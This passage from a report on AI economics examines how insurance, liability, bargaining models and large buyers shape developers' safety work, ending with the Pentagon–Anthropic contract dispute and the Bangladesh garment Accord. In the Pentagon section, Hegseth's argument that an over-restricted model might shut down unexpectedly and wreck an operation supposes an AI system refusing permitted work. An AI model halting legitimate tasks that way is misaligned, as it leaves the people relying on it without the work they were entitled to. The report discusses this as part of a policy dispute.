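But the test would save the insurer $540,000. If the insurer can see the results, it could offer the bank $300,000 off its premium for running the test. The bank would then spend $300,000 to gain $360,000, and the insurer would still be $240,000 better off. Insurance can therefore make firms more careful if the insurer inspects them and adjusts the price, but it makes them less careful if the insurer charges them all the same.

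So far, many insurers seem to prefer avoiding AI losses to pricing them. Verisk, whose ISO unit writes standard policy wording for American insurers, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect on 1 January 2026. They apply to commercial general liability policies, which cover claims such as injury, property damage and defamation. A shop whose chatbot falsely accuses a competitor of fraud might no longer be covered. Professional policies, including those for malpractice, have their own wording, so a company has to check each one.

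The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* warns that banks may face AI losses with little help from vendors or insurers. It cites a report by the broker Gallagher Re and MIT, according to which American lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025. That growth started from a very low base, since few companies used generative AI in 2021.

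If its insurance policy excludes the loss, the bank bears all of it and so has a reason to run the test again. But the bank doesn't learn what to fix from an exclusion, as it might from an insurer's inspection. If an uninsured small firm can't pay, its victims bear the loss.

Specialist insurers inspect AI models before covering them. Since 2018, Munich Re has sold insurance against AI performing worse than promised, and Armilla began selling a similar product with insurers at Lloyd's of London in 2025. Such a policy might pay out if a chatbot answered 95% of questions correctly at the start but only 85% later. The insured firm has to keep measuring accuracy to make a claim, so the policy encourages monitoring after launch as well as testing before it.

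There is little public evidence on how many firms buy such policies or how much a good test result reduces the premium. Early insurance against cyberattacks suggests that accurate pricing takes time. For *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies*, Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues (2019) read American insurers' filings with state regulators and found that some insurers had based their prices on competitors' rates or guesswork because they had little data on losses. Data on AI losses go out of date even faster, so insurers may be pricing this year's agents using claims from much weaker ones.

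### A simulated insurance market

Yuan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure*, simulated how AI adoption changes when firms can insure against AI failures. Their market had 300 firms in 11 sectors, four AI vendors, four private insurers and a backstop. The simulated losses came from an AI agent that did office tasks in a test environment, such as clearing out files and drafting emails, and a program converted its mistakes into costs. Every three simulated days, firms could choose whether to adopt AI and whether to insure it, unless they were bound by an existing contract. The researchers ran the 300-day simulation three times with insurance and three times without.

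| | Without insurance | With insurance |
|---|---|---|
| **Firms using AI at the end** | 75.0% | 84.4% |
| **Bankruptcies per run** | 4.33 | 1.33 |
| **Eligible losses left with firms** | $4.64 million | $3.08 million |

The gap in adoption averaged between 26 and 30 percentage points over each run, much wider than at the end, so insurance mostly led firms to adopt AI sooner. As a group, the firms paid $7.8 million in premiums and received $4.7 million in claims. That is a high price, but the insurance protected some of them from ruin.

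A small language model, Qwen3-8B, made the simulated firms' decisions, and it may have reproduced what textbooks say about insurance instead of what managers do. Yuan and colleagues checked that adoption followed realistic patterns, such as large firms and digital industries adopting first, but a model can get those patterns right and still be wrong about insurance. There were also only three pairs of runs, and the difference in bankruptcies comes from 13 failures without insurance and four with it.

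Most importantly, the simulation held moral hazard constant, so it can't show whether insured firms become careless. It suggests that insurance increases the number of uses, the first factor in exposure. If each firm using AI caused as much harm as before, the increase in adoption by the end of the simulation would raise total harm by about an eighth. Insurers would have to make firms safer by enough to offset that increase.

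### Does liability make buyers careful?

Learning about legal risk changed managers' plans for AI in one randomised experiment. Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues (2022) gave more than 1,000 American managers information about AI regulation, and told some of them how existing laws on negligence and discrimination apply to AI. *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns and Intent to Adopt AI?* reports that these managers attached more importance to safety, privacy and bias, and were less inclined to adopt AI. They also wanted to spend more on AI strategy and less on training staff and buying software. The strategy spending might go towards better testing, but less training could leave staff worse at spotting errors. The experiment measured intentions, and managers may act differently when a rival is about to launch.

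Studies of real behaviour in medicine, though not of AI, suggest that liability can reduce harm but can also prompt precautions that don't benefit patients. *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) examined five American states that had limited what patients could recover for pain and suffering. Preventable harm in hospitals gradually rose afterwards, which suggests that the threat of paying had kept hospitals more careful. *Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) used the fact that serving American soldiers could not sue over treatment in military hospitals, while their families could. Hospitals spent about 5% less on patients who couldn't sue, with no measurable difference in their health, so some of the extra care for the others had apparently protected only the doctors.

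Companies that deploy AI have similar ways to protect themselves without making the system safer. A bank could have a clerk click "approve" on every recommendation so that it can point to human review, or it could add a warning to every answer. *Moffatt* suggests that courts won't always accept these defenses, but a warning costs almost nothing to add. In the British survey of financial firms, nearly all had AI policies but only about half monitored their systems, which fits this pattern.

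New York City's law on hiring software shows that a legal duty can achieve little if companies can decide for themselves whether it applies. Since 2023, employers that rely heavily on such software have had to tell applicants about the software and publish a yearly bias audit by an independent auditor. For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), student investigators looked for these notices and audits at 391 employers and found 18 audits and 13 notices. The missing documents don't prove that anyone broke the law, because employers are exempt if their software doesn't substantially replace human judgement, and outsiders can't tell which employers are exempt.

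Mills notes that penalties in New York can reach $1,500 a day for each violation. Over a year, that is about $550,000. If an employer thinks it has a 1% chance of getting caught, the expected penalty is about $5,500, which may be less than the price of an audit. In December 2025, the state comptroller criticised the city's enforcement of the law.

An employer that publishes an audit may still have an unfair system. Sellers describes Stanford research in which a hiring tool could pass an audit of its overall results while still systematically screening people out. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white applicants apply for warehouse jobs, and as many of each apply for engineering jobs. The tool accepts 70 Black and 50 white applicants for the warehouse jobs, but 30 Black and 50 white applicants for the engineering jobs. It passes the audit because it accepts half of each group overall, although Black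 applicants for engineering jobs have a much worse chance than white ones.

Firms also can't respond sensibly to duties that keep changing. A company that prepared early for Colorado's 2024 law may have paid for impact assessments that the state no longer requires, while one that did nothing saved the money. The EU's postponement also rewarded companies that waited. The assessments may still have been useful if they led a company to find and fix errors, but a company that did them only to satisfy the law would probably wait longer next time.

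## Whether customers' demands change what developers build

A bank that has to pay for its AI system's mistakes will want fewer of them. It can do more safety work itself or pay the developer more for a model that makes fewer mistakes. The developer has a financial reason to build that model only if enough of its income depends on doing so.

### One developer and ten customers

Tsoy's economic model, the one with the travel agencies, shows how customers' demands could change what developers build. The developer does some safety work, such as training its AI to avoid bad answers, and then negotiates a fee with each customer, who can do further safety work. Since the customers bear the whole cost of accidents, the developer gains from safety only through the fees.

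The table lists the symbols, with made-up values for an example.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| **m** | Number of customers | 10 |
| **n** | Developer's safety work, where 1 means nothing beyond the basic model | Developer chooses |
| **k** | Safety work that one customer adds | Customer chooses |
| **ρ** | How well the developer's work carries over to customers' tasks, between 0 and 1 | 0.5 |
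| **β** | How fast accidents fall as safety work adds up | 1 |
| **b** | Accident cost per unit sold, with the basic model, that safety work could remove | b × A = 400 |
| **A** | Profit a customer loses when its cost per unit sold rises by 1 | b × A = 400 |
| **λ** | Price of one unit of safety work for a customer | 1 |
| **λ_p** | Price of one unit of safety work for the developer | 1 |
| **φ** | Developer's bargaining power, meaning its share of the gains from each deal | 0.5 or 0.2 |

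A customer's total safety is its own safety work, k, plus the useful part of the developer's, n^ρ. Its accident losses are bA divided by total safety raised to the power β. In the example, a customer loses 400 with the basic model, 40 if its total safety is 10, and 20 if its total safety is 20.

Each unit of safety helps less than the one before. Going from 10 to 11 cuts a customer's losses by 3.6 and costs 1, so it is worth doing. Going from 20 to 21 would save only 0.95, so the customer stops at 20. In general, it tops up the developer's work to a level k_m:

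k = max(0, k_m − n^ρ), where k_m = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

Every customer in the example reaches 20, no matter how little the developer does. The developer's choice affects only who does the work and the total cost.

If the developer raises n from 1 to 6.25, it spends 5.25. Its useful contribution to each customer rises from 1 to 2.5 (the square root of 6.25), so each customer saves 1.5 on its own safety work and the ten together save 15. Customers will pay more for a model that saves them work. If the developer has half the bargaining power, its fees rise by 7.5, which more than covers the 5.25. As long as customers still top up and pay a flat subscription fee, the developer's best choice is:

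n = (mφρλ/λ_p)^(1/(1−ρ)), but never below 1

With φ = 0.5, this gives (10 × 0.5 × 0.5)² = 6.25. With φ = 0.2, it gives 1, so the developer does no extra safety work. The last column of the next table shows the choice that would minimise total spending if the developer and its customers coordinated and each customer still reached 20.

| | φ = 0.2 | φ = 0.5 | Coordinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Developer's safety work (n)** | 1 | 6.25 | 25 |
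| **Each customer's safety work (k)** | 19 | 17.5 | 15 |
| **Developer's spending** | 0 | 5.25 | 24 |
| **Ten customers' spending** | 190 | 175 | 150 |
| **Total spending on safety** | 190 | 180.25 | 174 |

Here, customers with more bargaining power get less safe models, because pushing down the fee also reduces the developer's reward for safety. A developer that could keep the whole gain (φ = 1) would choose 25 without any coordination. Customers will usually still prefer to have that power, since they keep more of what the AI saves them, but they end up doing safety work that the developer could have done more cheaply for everyone.

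They can avoid this by bargaining for safety as well as price. Suppose φ is 0.2, and the ten customers each agree to pay an extra 3 if the developer raises n to 25, with no other change in fees. The developer receives 30 for work that costs 24, and each customer pays 3 to save 4, whereas a customer acting alone would have to pay 24 to save 4. But a customer could refuse to pay and still save 4 if at least eight of the others paid, because eight payments are just enough to cover the developer's costs.

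The ten customers could instead all refuse to buy a model with n below 25. Tsoy analyses a legal minimum for the developer's own safety work, which would have the same effect. In Tsoy's model, a minimum never lowers customers' total safety, although a very strict one could drive the developer out of the market.

Charging by usage, which brings in most of Anthropic's revenue, further weakens the developer's motive for safety work. A usage fee raises a customer's cost on every sale, so the customer loses some business to rivals. Tsoy measures the similarity of competitors' products on a scale from 0 to 1. With ten customers and a similarity of 0.5, each $1 the developer collects in usage fees costs the customer about $1.23. The developer can therefore recover less of what its safety work is worth, and with φ = 0.5 it would choose a level of safety work of about 4.1 instead of 6.25.

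### Why competition makes these customers careful

Competition led both firms in the two-firm game to skip testing, but in Tsoy's model it leads customers to do more safety work than would maximise their joint profit. A firm with many accidents has higher costs, so it loses sales to its rivals. Cutting accidents wins some of those sales back, which is a gain for the firm but a loss for its rivals. With a similarity of 0.5, ten firms maximising their joint profit would each stop at 10 in the example, compared with 20 under competition. If they also counted what consumers gain from lower prices, they would stop at about 19.4. This figure still leaves out any uncompensated harm to consumers.

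The two games differ mainly in whether safety work causes delay. Testing in the two-firm game takes time, and the other firm can win customers in the meantime. Safety work in Tsoy's model costs money but doesn't delay anything. Competition is therefore more likely to encourage work that a company can do while its system is running, such as retraining a live chatbot, than tests that hold up a launch.

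It also matters that Tsoy's customers pay for all the accidents. If they paid for only a quarter, each would stop at 10. Similarly, both firms in the two-firm game tested when skipping the tests became expensive enough for them.

Adding competitors doesn't necessarily increase safety, because each firm then has fewer sales to protect. If the market in the example had two firms instead of ten, each would go up to about 30.

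Tsoy also considers what happens if the developer has to pay for some of the accidents. In an earlier example, a law that moved half of a bank's liability to the developer led the bank to drop a worthwhile test. In Tsoy's extended model, dividing the same liability differently changes only the fees. The developer charges more to cover its share and negotiates the customer's safety work along with the price, so it could insist on the test. In practice, that would require a contract that specifies the customer's safety work and lets the developer check it.

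### When a requirement backfires

A safety requirement that applies only to the developer's customers can make the final product less safe. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) proves this for a mathematical model with one developer and one specialist company that adapts the developer's technology for a particular use. The developer first makes the technology safe to some level, and then the specialist makes it safer. Safer products earn more revenue, which the two companies share.

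Suppose revenue equals the product's final safety, two companies split it equally, and each spends the square of the safety it adds. With no requirement, each adds 0.25, so the product reaches 0.5. Each company earns 0.25 and spends 0.0625, for a profit of 0.1875.

Now suppose a regulator requires the specialist's product to reach a safety level of 0.49, slightly below its current 0.5. The developer can stop all its safety work, because the specialist has to reach 0.49 to sell anything. The developer's revenue falls only to 0.245, and it no longer spends anything. The specialist spends 0.24 to earn 0.245, so it still makes a tiny profit. The requirement has lowered safety from 0.5 to 0.49.

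A minimum of 0.4 would lower it to 0.4, for the same reason. With a minimum below 0.375, the developer would do better to return to its original plan, and a minimum above 0.5 can't make the product less safe than before.

Laufer and colleagues show that for any division of revenue that gives each company a share, some weak requirement backfires. But a specialist with more bargaining power is less vulnerable. If it keeps 80% of the revenue, only requirements between 0.45 and 0.5 backfire.

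Requirements on both companies work much better. If the developer has to reach a safety level of 0.5 and the finished product has to reach 1, safety doubles and each company earns 0.25 instead of 0.1875. The companies couldn't rely on an informal promise, because once the developer had done its part, the specialist would earn more by leaving the product below 1.

Tsoy finds no such backfiring, and attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' cost formula and their simpler treatment of competition and bargaining. The timing of the bargain probably matters too. In Laufer and colleagues' paper, the companies agree on their shares before the developer starts work, so the developer loses little by leaving the work to the specialist. Tsoy's customers negotiate after the developer has finished, and they pay less for a model that leaves them more to do. A real buyer can get closer to the position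 of Tsoy's customers by testing a model before agreeing on a price.

### Customers who can't add their own safety work

So far, every customer has been able to make up for a poor model. Many real ones can't, including hospitals that don't even test the AI they buy. Tsoy doesn't work through this case, but the same equations can be adapted to customers who have to take the model as it comes. With φ = 0.5 and the other values as before, they give these results:

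| Customers who can't top up | Developer's safety work (n) | Their total safety | Their accident losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 6.25 | – | – |
| **1 of 10** | 31 | 5.5 | 72 |
| **5 of 10** | 70 | 8.4 | 48 |
| **All 10** | 100 | 10 | 40 |

The developer does much more safety work when some customers can't add their own. For a customer that can, the developer's work saves only what the same work would have cost it. For one that can't, the developer's work prevents accidents, which is worth far more, so the customer will pay far more for it. Customers that depend on the developer are still worse off than the others, who reach 20 and lose only 20 to accidents.

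Bargaining power now affects safety as well as the cost of achieving it. If no customer can top up and φ falls from 0.5 to 0.2, the developer chooses 54 instead of 100, and each customer's accident losses rise from 40 to 54.

All of this assumes that customers can see how safe the model is before they agree on a fee. A hospital that can't retrain or test a model may not be able to tell whether it is safe, and then has no reason to pay more for a safer one. Suppose five of the ten customers can neither add to the model's safety nor judge it. The developer chooses a safety level of about 1.6, based only on what the other five will pay. The five who can't judge the model's safety then each lose 320 to accidents, compared with 48 if they could.

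Independent audits of developers would therefore be especially valuable to customers with little expertise.

Tsoy's accident formula is meant for frequent, fairly small errors, such as bad advice about a booking, that decline predictably with more training data. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks. Tsoy also assumes that AI gives each firm only a modest cost advantage. A company that would go out of business without AI might accept a worse deal, which could lead the developer to make a quite different choice.

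### How much developers depend on business customers

Developers have a reason to listen to businesses, which provide a large share of their revenue. Enterprise customers paying by usage provided about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, or $13.1 billion out of $16.28 billion, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). OpenAI depends less on businesses, which it reported in April provided more than 40% of its revenue and were on pace to match consumers by the end of 2026, according to MarketScale's *Enterprise AI hits an inflection point*.

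The top 1% of these customers provide 80% of enterprise revenue at both developers, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI and Anthropic Get 80% of Revenue From 1% of Customers*. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI and Anthropic’s top 1% of customers* (2026) traces the figure to Ramp, so it covers only Ramp's customers. Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing also shows that large customers provide most of its revenue. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by an investment research company, reports that about 11,900 customers spending at least $100,000 each provided 74% of revenue over the year to September 2026.

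Some customers are so large that losing one would significantly reduce a developer's revenue. Two unnamed customers each provided 12% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, or about $550 million each, according to *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (McEachran, 2026). In the first nine months of 2026, no customer provided more than 10%, and the top five together provided about 25%. A customer that spends $550 million can ask for its own safety tests or contract terms, while a hospital that spends $120,000 probably has to accept the standard ones.

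In Tsoy's model, however, one giant customer has little effect on the developer's safety work. If all customers top up and pay subscription fees, each counts equally whatever its size, because the developer's work saves each the same amount. If one of the ten customers in the example is strong enough to cut the developer's share of the gains from their deal to 0.2, while the share from the others stays at 0.5, the developer's safety work falls only from 6.25 to about 5.5. Size matters more when customers can't top up, because large customers have more to lose from accidents.

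Many businesses also don't buy directly from the developer. McEachran reports that 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through its cloud partners. A hospital's complaint about a summary tool might have to pass through the tool's vendor and a cloud company before it reaches anyone who trains the model.

Some customers want fewer restrictions. According to Sacra, Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms provided 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Some of those violations may have had nothing to do with safety, but enforcing the rules can still cost the company sales.

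### How easily customers can switch

Customers who can leave have more influence over a developer. Kahn reports that many of Anthropic's contracts let customers cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. Sacra describes companies that use both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models and move work between them when a new release does a task better. The legal software company Spellbook moved much of its spending on models to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a product that competed with Spellbook's.

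Market shares have also changed quickly. Appalach-AI's blog post *Anthropic Hits 40% of Enterprise AI Spend* puts OpenAI's share of the enterprise market at 27%, down from 50% in 2023. It says Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together have about 88%, so customers who leave one of the three mostly have the other two to choose from.

Customers can reduce their dependence on all three by using open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt. Sacra notes that Cursor, which makes AI coding software, built one of its own models on an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Investors have guessed that Cursor and GitHub Copilot were Anthropic's two largest customers in 2025, according to 程 (2026), in *Anthropic招股书，全招了*. Both let their users choose between several developers' models.

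Switching still takes work. A bank has to validate the new model, for example, so it won't switch for a small improvement. That gives developers some protection from price competition.

In Tsoy's extension to several developers, a rival's model lowers the fees customers pay without changing how much safety work the developer does. Fees fall because customers have a better alternative, but safety work stays the same because an extra unit of safety is worth just as much to customers as before. This result relies on some cost of switching, since otherwise developers would keep cutting prices until none made a profit. The extension also doesn't let developers compete for customers by offering safer models. Real customers could leave after a serious accident, which would give developers a stronger reason to prevent one. But if customers mostly switch to whichever model writes the best code, easy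 switching pushes developers to spend on coding ability instead.

Kahn reports that Anthropic has been trying to move customers to multi-year contracts with minimum spending and lower prices. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* advises customers to resist long contracts to avoid lock-in. A customer that signs one loses much of its power to leave, so it should ask for safety terms in return, as well as a discount.

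### Whether safety affects which model customers choose

There is little evidence on whether customers' demands change what developers build. In mid-2026, companies seemed to complain mainly about cost and value, according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). A company worried about its AI bill may still care about accidents, but it will have more trouble justifying a safer model that costs more.

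Anthropic's recent results suggest that performance matters a lot to customers. Its revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter of 2026 and by 47% in the third, a slowdown that *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) also describes. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes the slowdown partly to rivals' models being better in practice and partly to problems with data retention. If that is right, some customers did hold back because of how a developer handles their data. Customers can compare data retention much more easily than rates of harmful errors, because they can read about it in a contract.

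*Meet the father of Claude*, an article by the investment firm InterCapital, claims that Anthropic's governance and published safety research have made the company the default choice in finance, law, defence and health care. The article gives no data for this, and a firm writing for investors has a reason to make Anthropic sound attractive. Customers in those industries may also choose Anthropic because its models are good at reading long documents, which the article mentions.

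According to the article, these customers screen for governance when they buy. Screening may give developers a weaker incentive than they have in Tsoy's model, where every improvement in safety raises the fee a little. If buyers only check that a developer passes, and then choose on price and performance, the developer gains nothing by doing better than the minimum. The incentive also depends on what the screen covers. Developers can satisfy a bank that only asks for a safety policy by writing one, but they have a reason to reduce serious errors if the bank tests models on its own cases and rejects those with too many.

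Anthropic's filing doesn't suggest that the company expects customers to pay much extra for safety. Mowshowitz thinks the company plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety in the filing, and Sacra reports that the company warns there that stronger safeguards could limit deployments or delay releases. This is only weak evidence, because companies have to describe their risks in such filings and may leave out advantages they can't prove. Records of buyers choosing a slower or more expensive model because it made fewer harmful errors would be stronger evidence, but companies rarely publish them.

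## When customers' requirements have changed suppliers

AI developers have rewritten some of their terms after business customers complained. Suppliers in other industries have made larger changes, such as adding fire doors, to keep their customers. To judge how much customers caused a change, it helps to know who asked for it, how they could check that the supplier had made it, and what the supplier would have lost by refusing.

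### Training on customers' data

Until 1 March 2023, OpenAI could train its models on data that companies sent through its API (the connection that lets other software use a model) unless they opted out. It then switched to using such data only if the customer opted in. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later told CNBC that customers "clearly want us not to train on their data", as quoted in Neowin's *OpenAI no longer uses API customer data to train its LLMs*.

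That is direct evidence that customers caused the change, although a company has an obvious reason to say it listens to its customers. The concession may also have required little change from OpenAI, since Altman said in the same interview that the company hadn't trained on API data "for a while", according to Search Engine Journal. Samsung's ban on employees using chatbots, which Neowin mentions, can't have prompted the new terms because it became public in May, two months after them, but it does show what OpenAI risked if companies stayed worried.

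Individual users got less than business customers did. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* stated in March 2026 that the company still trains on people's ChatGPT conversations unless they opt out. Someone who objects can cancel one subscription, whereas a company can keep a chatbot away from 100,000 employees. Bargaining power is probably part of the reason for the different defaults, but it may not be the only one, since many businesses also have legal duties to keep data confidential and couldn't have used the service on the old terms.

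On the same day, Altman also announced that OpenAI had removed its "pre-launch review" and made its usage policies "more developer-friendly", according to the post that Gizmodo (2023) reproduced. Customers who build products on a model want to keep their data private and to launch without waiting for approval. OpenAI gave them both, but ending the review removed a check on how they would use the model.

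### Copyright indemnities

In September 2023 Microsoft promised to defend business customers sued for copyright infringement over the output of its Copilot assistants, and to pay any judgment or settlement. Smith and Nowbar (2023) wrote in *Microsoft announces new Copilot Copyright Commitment for customers* that customers had been asking whether they could use the output without worrying about copyright claims. Microsoft had already been defending customers against patent claims for about two decades.

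Foley (2023), in *Why Microsoft's Copilot Copyright Commitment may not mean much for customers (yet)*, described Microsoft's promise as an attempt to get ahead of obstacles to adoption. Suppose an AI assistant costs $100,000 a year, and 50 of the 1,000 companies willing to pay that hold back because of copyright. An indemnity that reassures those 50 brings in $5 million a year. If the vendor expects to pay $2 million a year in legal costs, it gains from offering the indemnity even if no customer insists on one. Willison (2023), in *Microsoft announces new Copilot Copyright Commitment for customers*, noted that other vendors were making similar promises by October. A vendor without one would have looked riskier by then.

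The indemnity also gave both sides a reason to prevent infringement. Microsoft now pays when its filters fail, so it gains from improving them. Customers are covered only if they leave the filters on and don't try to produce infringing material. In November 2023, Microsoft extended the indemnity to companies building on OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, but required them to put specified safeguards in place first.

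It therefore seems clearer that customers brought about the indemnities than that they brought about the change on training data. But the indemnities cover copyright claims, not harmful errors. Vendors can probably estimate copyright losses more easily than losses from errors, and a few court cases may settle most of the uncertainty about copyright.

### JPMorgan Chase's letter

In April 2025 Opet, the head of information security at JPMorgan Chase, America's largest bank, told software suppliers in *An open letter to third-party suppliers* (Opet, 2025) that they were putting features ahead of security. Opet wrote that several suppliers had suffered security incidents over the previous three years and that the bank had had to cut off some that were compromised. Opet considered annual compliance checks inadequate and wanted products that are secure by default and continuous evidence that security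 controls work.

The letter was mainly about software that customers reach over the internet and connect to their own systems. One of its examples was an AI tool that reads employees' email to organise their calendars. An attacker who breaks into the tool's supplier may get the email too. The letter does not require suppliers to document their AI's training data or fairness assessments, although Buckley (2025), in *Infrastructure for Trust*, described it as doing so. It also sets no deadline or penalty. Opet urged other customers to reject unsafe ways of connecting software, but did not commit JPMorgan to leaving any particular supplier.

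Five months later, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, published the *SaaS Security Capability Framework (SSCF)* (2025), a common list of security controls that software vendors should offer customers. MSSP Alert presented it as an effort to address the issues Opet had raised. The letter may have drawn attention to the list, but the work began earlier. The group had invited comments on a final draft in February, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *SaaS Technical Controls Development* (2025), and the comment period closed three weeks before the letter appeared.

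JPMorgan could still change its own contracts. JPMorganChase's *Supplier Minimum Control Requirements* (2025), a log of changes made that December, shows that suppliers now have to list the components of all their software, encrypt every storage device that holds the bank's data, and run a formal programme of simulated attacks on their own systems. These new requirements fit the letter's aims, though the log doesn't mention the letter. The bank also dropped some requirements, including one to scan systems for vulnerabilities before use. None of the changes is specific to AI.

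These requirements have more force than the letter because suppliers agree to them by contract. But there is no public record of a supplier redesigning its product or losing JPMorgan's business as a result.

### Governments as buyers

The US government buys enough software to influence what vendors offer, but it has changed its AI requirements quickly. *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2024), a memo from the White House budget office (OMB), gave agencies until December 2024 to bring contracts for AI that affects people's rights or safety into line with its risk rules. It also required agencies to avoid becoming dependent on one vendor. The memo was in force for about six months.

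In April 2025 the Trump administration replaced it with a memo called *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*. Under the new memo, vendors may not train commercial models on an agency's non-public data without the agency's consent, and contracts for "high-impact" AI must support the testing and monitoring that a companion memo requires of agencies. Neither this memo nor the one it replaced covers national security systems. In December 2025 the budget office added that contracts for language models must require the models to be truthful and politically neutral.

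Most of this relies on documents from the vendor. The ban on training also gave agencies roughly what business customers had been getting since 2023, so it probably changed little at the developers. Such quick changes, like those to Colorado's AI law, reward companies that wait before complying.

American states ask less of their suppliers. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) analysed AI contracts in California, Florida and Utah and classed 77% of their provisions as standard boilerplate. Only 5.3% dealt with transparency, 3.0% with cybersecurity, and 2.4% with fairness and accountability. These shares don't measure how strong the provisions are, since one sentence that lets a state test a product and cancel the contract could matter more than ten pages of principles. Some of the contracts last a decade or more, so a state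 that leaves such a sentence out may have to wait years to add it.

States can bargain together by having one state negotiate a contract that other states and local governments can then adopt without running their own competition. A good testing clause in such a contract would protect dozens of governments, but the Federation warns that shared contracts can also concentrate risk, because a bad clause would leave them all with the same weakness.

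In poorer countries, the development banks and charities that fund AI projects could make demands much as a buyer does. No major funder of this kind makes independent evaluation a condition of funding, according to *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026). The paper found fewer than 20 published audits and assessments of AI systems in use across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean and South and Southeast Asia over the past decade. One completed audit found that a child-welfare system that scored 3.9 million children mostly detected poverty. Nobody released the report, so outsiders could not use it to press the government or its supplier to fix the system. Galdon Clavell and Magaard's organisation, Eticas, carried out that audit and would gain work if funders required more audits.

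### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company had loosened its terms for national security customers but still banned the use of its model, Claude, for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

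In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive on 24 February and gave the company three days to agree. Anthropic refused, and in early March Hegseth declared Claude a supply chain risk and the department ordered its removal within 180 days, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts from the court's opinion.

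Both sides argued that their position was safer. Anthropic said that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights. Hegseth argued that a model with too many restrictions might shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail. That is a reasonable worry for a buyer, and a supplier could address it by testing how the model behaves in such operations. The Pentagon's demand went further, because it would have removed the supplier's contractual limits on any lawful use, even where the model was unreliable.

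Refusing cost Anthropic much more than the contract. Even if the Pentagon had paid the whole $200 million within six months, that would have been only about 1% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Companies that work for the Pentagon have to keep Claude out of that work, and some may find it simpler to stop using it altogether, which lawyers quoted in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* advise contractors to consider. Unlike an ordinary customer, the Pentagon could drive away other customers as well as withdraw its own business.

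Hegseth had issued the two designations under different laws, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts. Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* that a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation in August as "unlawful retaliation". She also blocked a government-wide ban on Anthropic and an order that would have stopped military contractors from doing any business with the company. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, so the Pentagon can still exclude Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work on them.

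On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider the ruling. It argues that the ruling lets the government punish American companies for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably rehear the case, but the court had not yet said whether it would.

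A large buyer can use its bargaining power to demand safeguards or to demand their removal. The Pentagon has so far not got Anthropic to drop its limits, but it has shown other developers what can happen if they refuse, and a developer that depended more on government work might have given in.

### Garment factories in Bangladesh

On 24 April 2013 the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Foreign clothing brands had inspected factories in Bangladesh for years, but they had mostly checked working conditions rather than structural safety. Each brand also acted alone when it found a problem.

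Within weeks, brands began to sign the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh with two international trade unions. More than 200 brands eventually joined, and the Accord covered about 1,600 factories. Independent engineers inspected each factory and published what they found. If a factory refused to make repairs, every brand in the Accord had to stop buying from it. The brands also had to make sure that factories could afford the work, for example by lending them money or paying higher prices.

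The unions could take a brand to arbitration if it didn't meet its obligations, and they did so twice. One brand agreed to pay $2.3 million to settle. Enforcement mattered because brands had their own reasons to go easy on a cheap supplier, and they could have done so under a voluntary promise.

By the end of the Accord's first five years, factories had fixed more than 80% of the hazards that the first inspections found. Some would have made repairs anyway after such a disaster, so not all of the repairs were due to the Accord. The Accord's engineers also had not been checking boilers, and in 2017 a boiler explosion killed more than ten people at a factory the Accord covered.

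The best evidence on cause and effect comes from a second group of brands, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, whose members were mostly North American. Bangladeshi law requires larger factories to have a safety committee of workers and managers, but many had one only on paper. *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* (2024), by the economist Laura Boudreau in *Econometrica*, reports an experiment with the Alliance's 29 buyers and 84 of their suppliers. The buyers enforced the law at a randomly chosen group of these factories, and Boudreau compared that group with the rest over almost a year.

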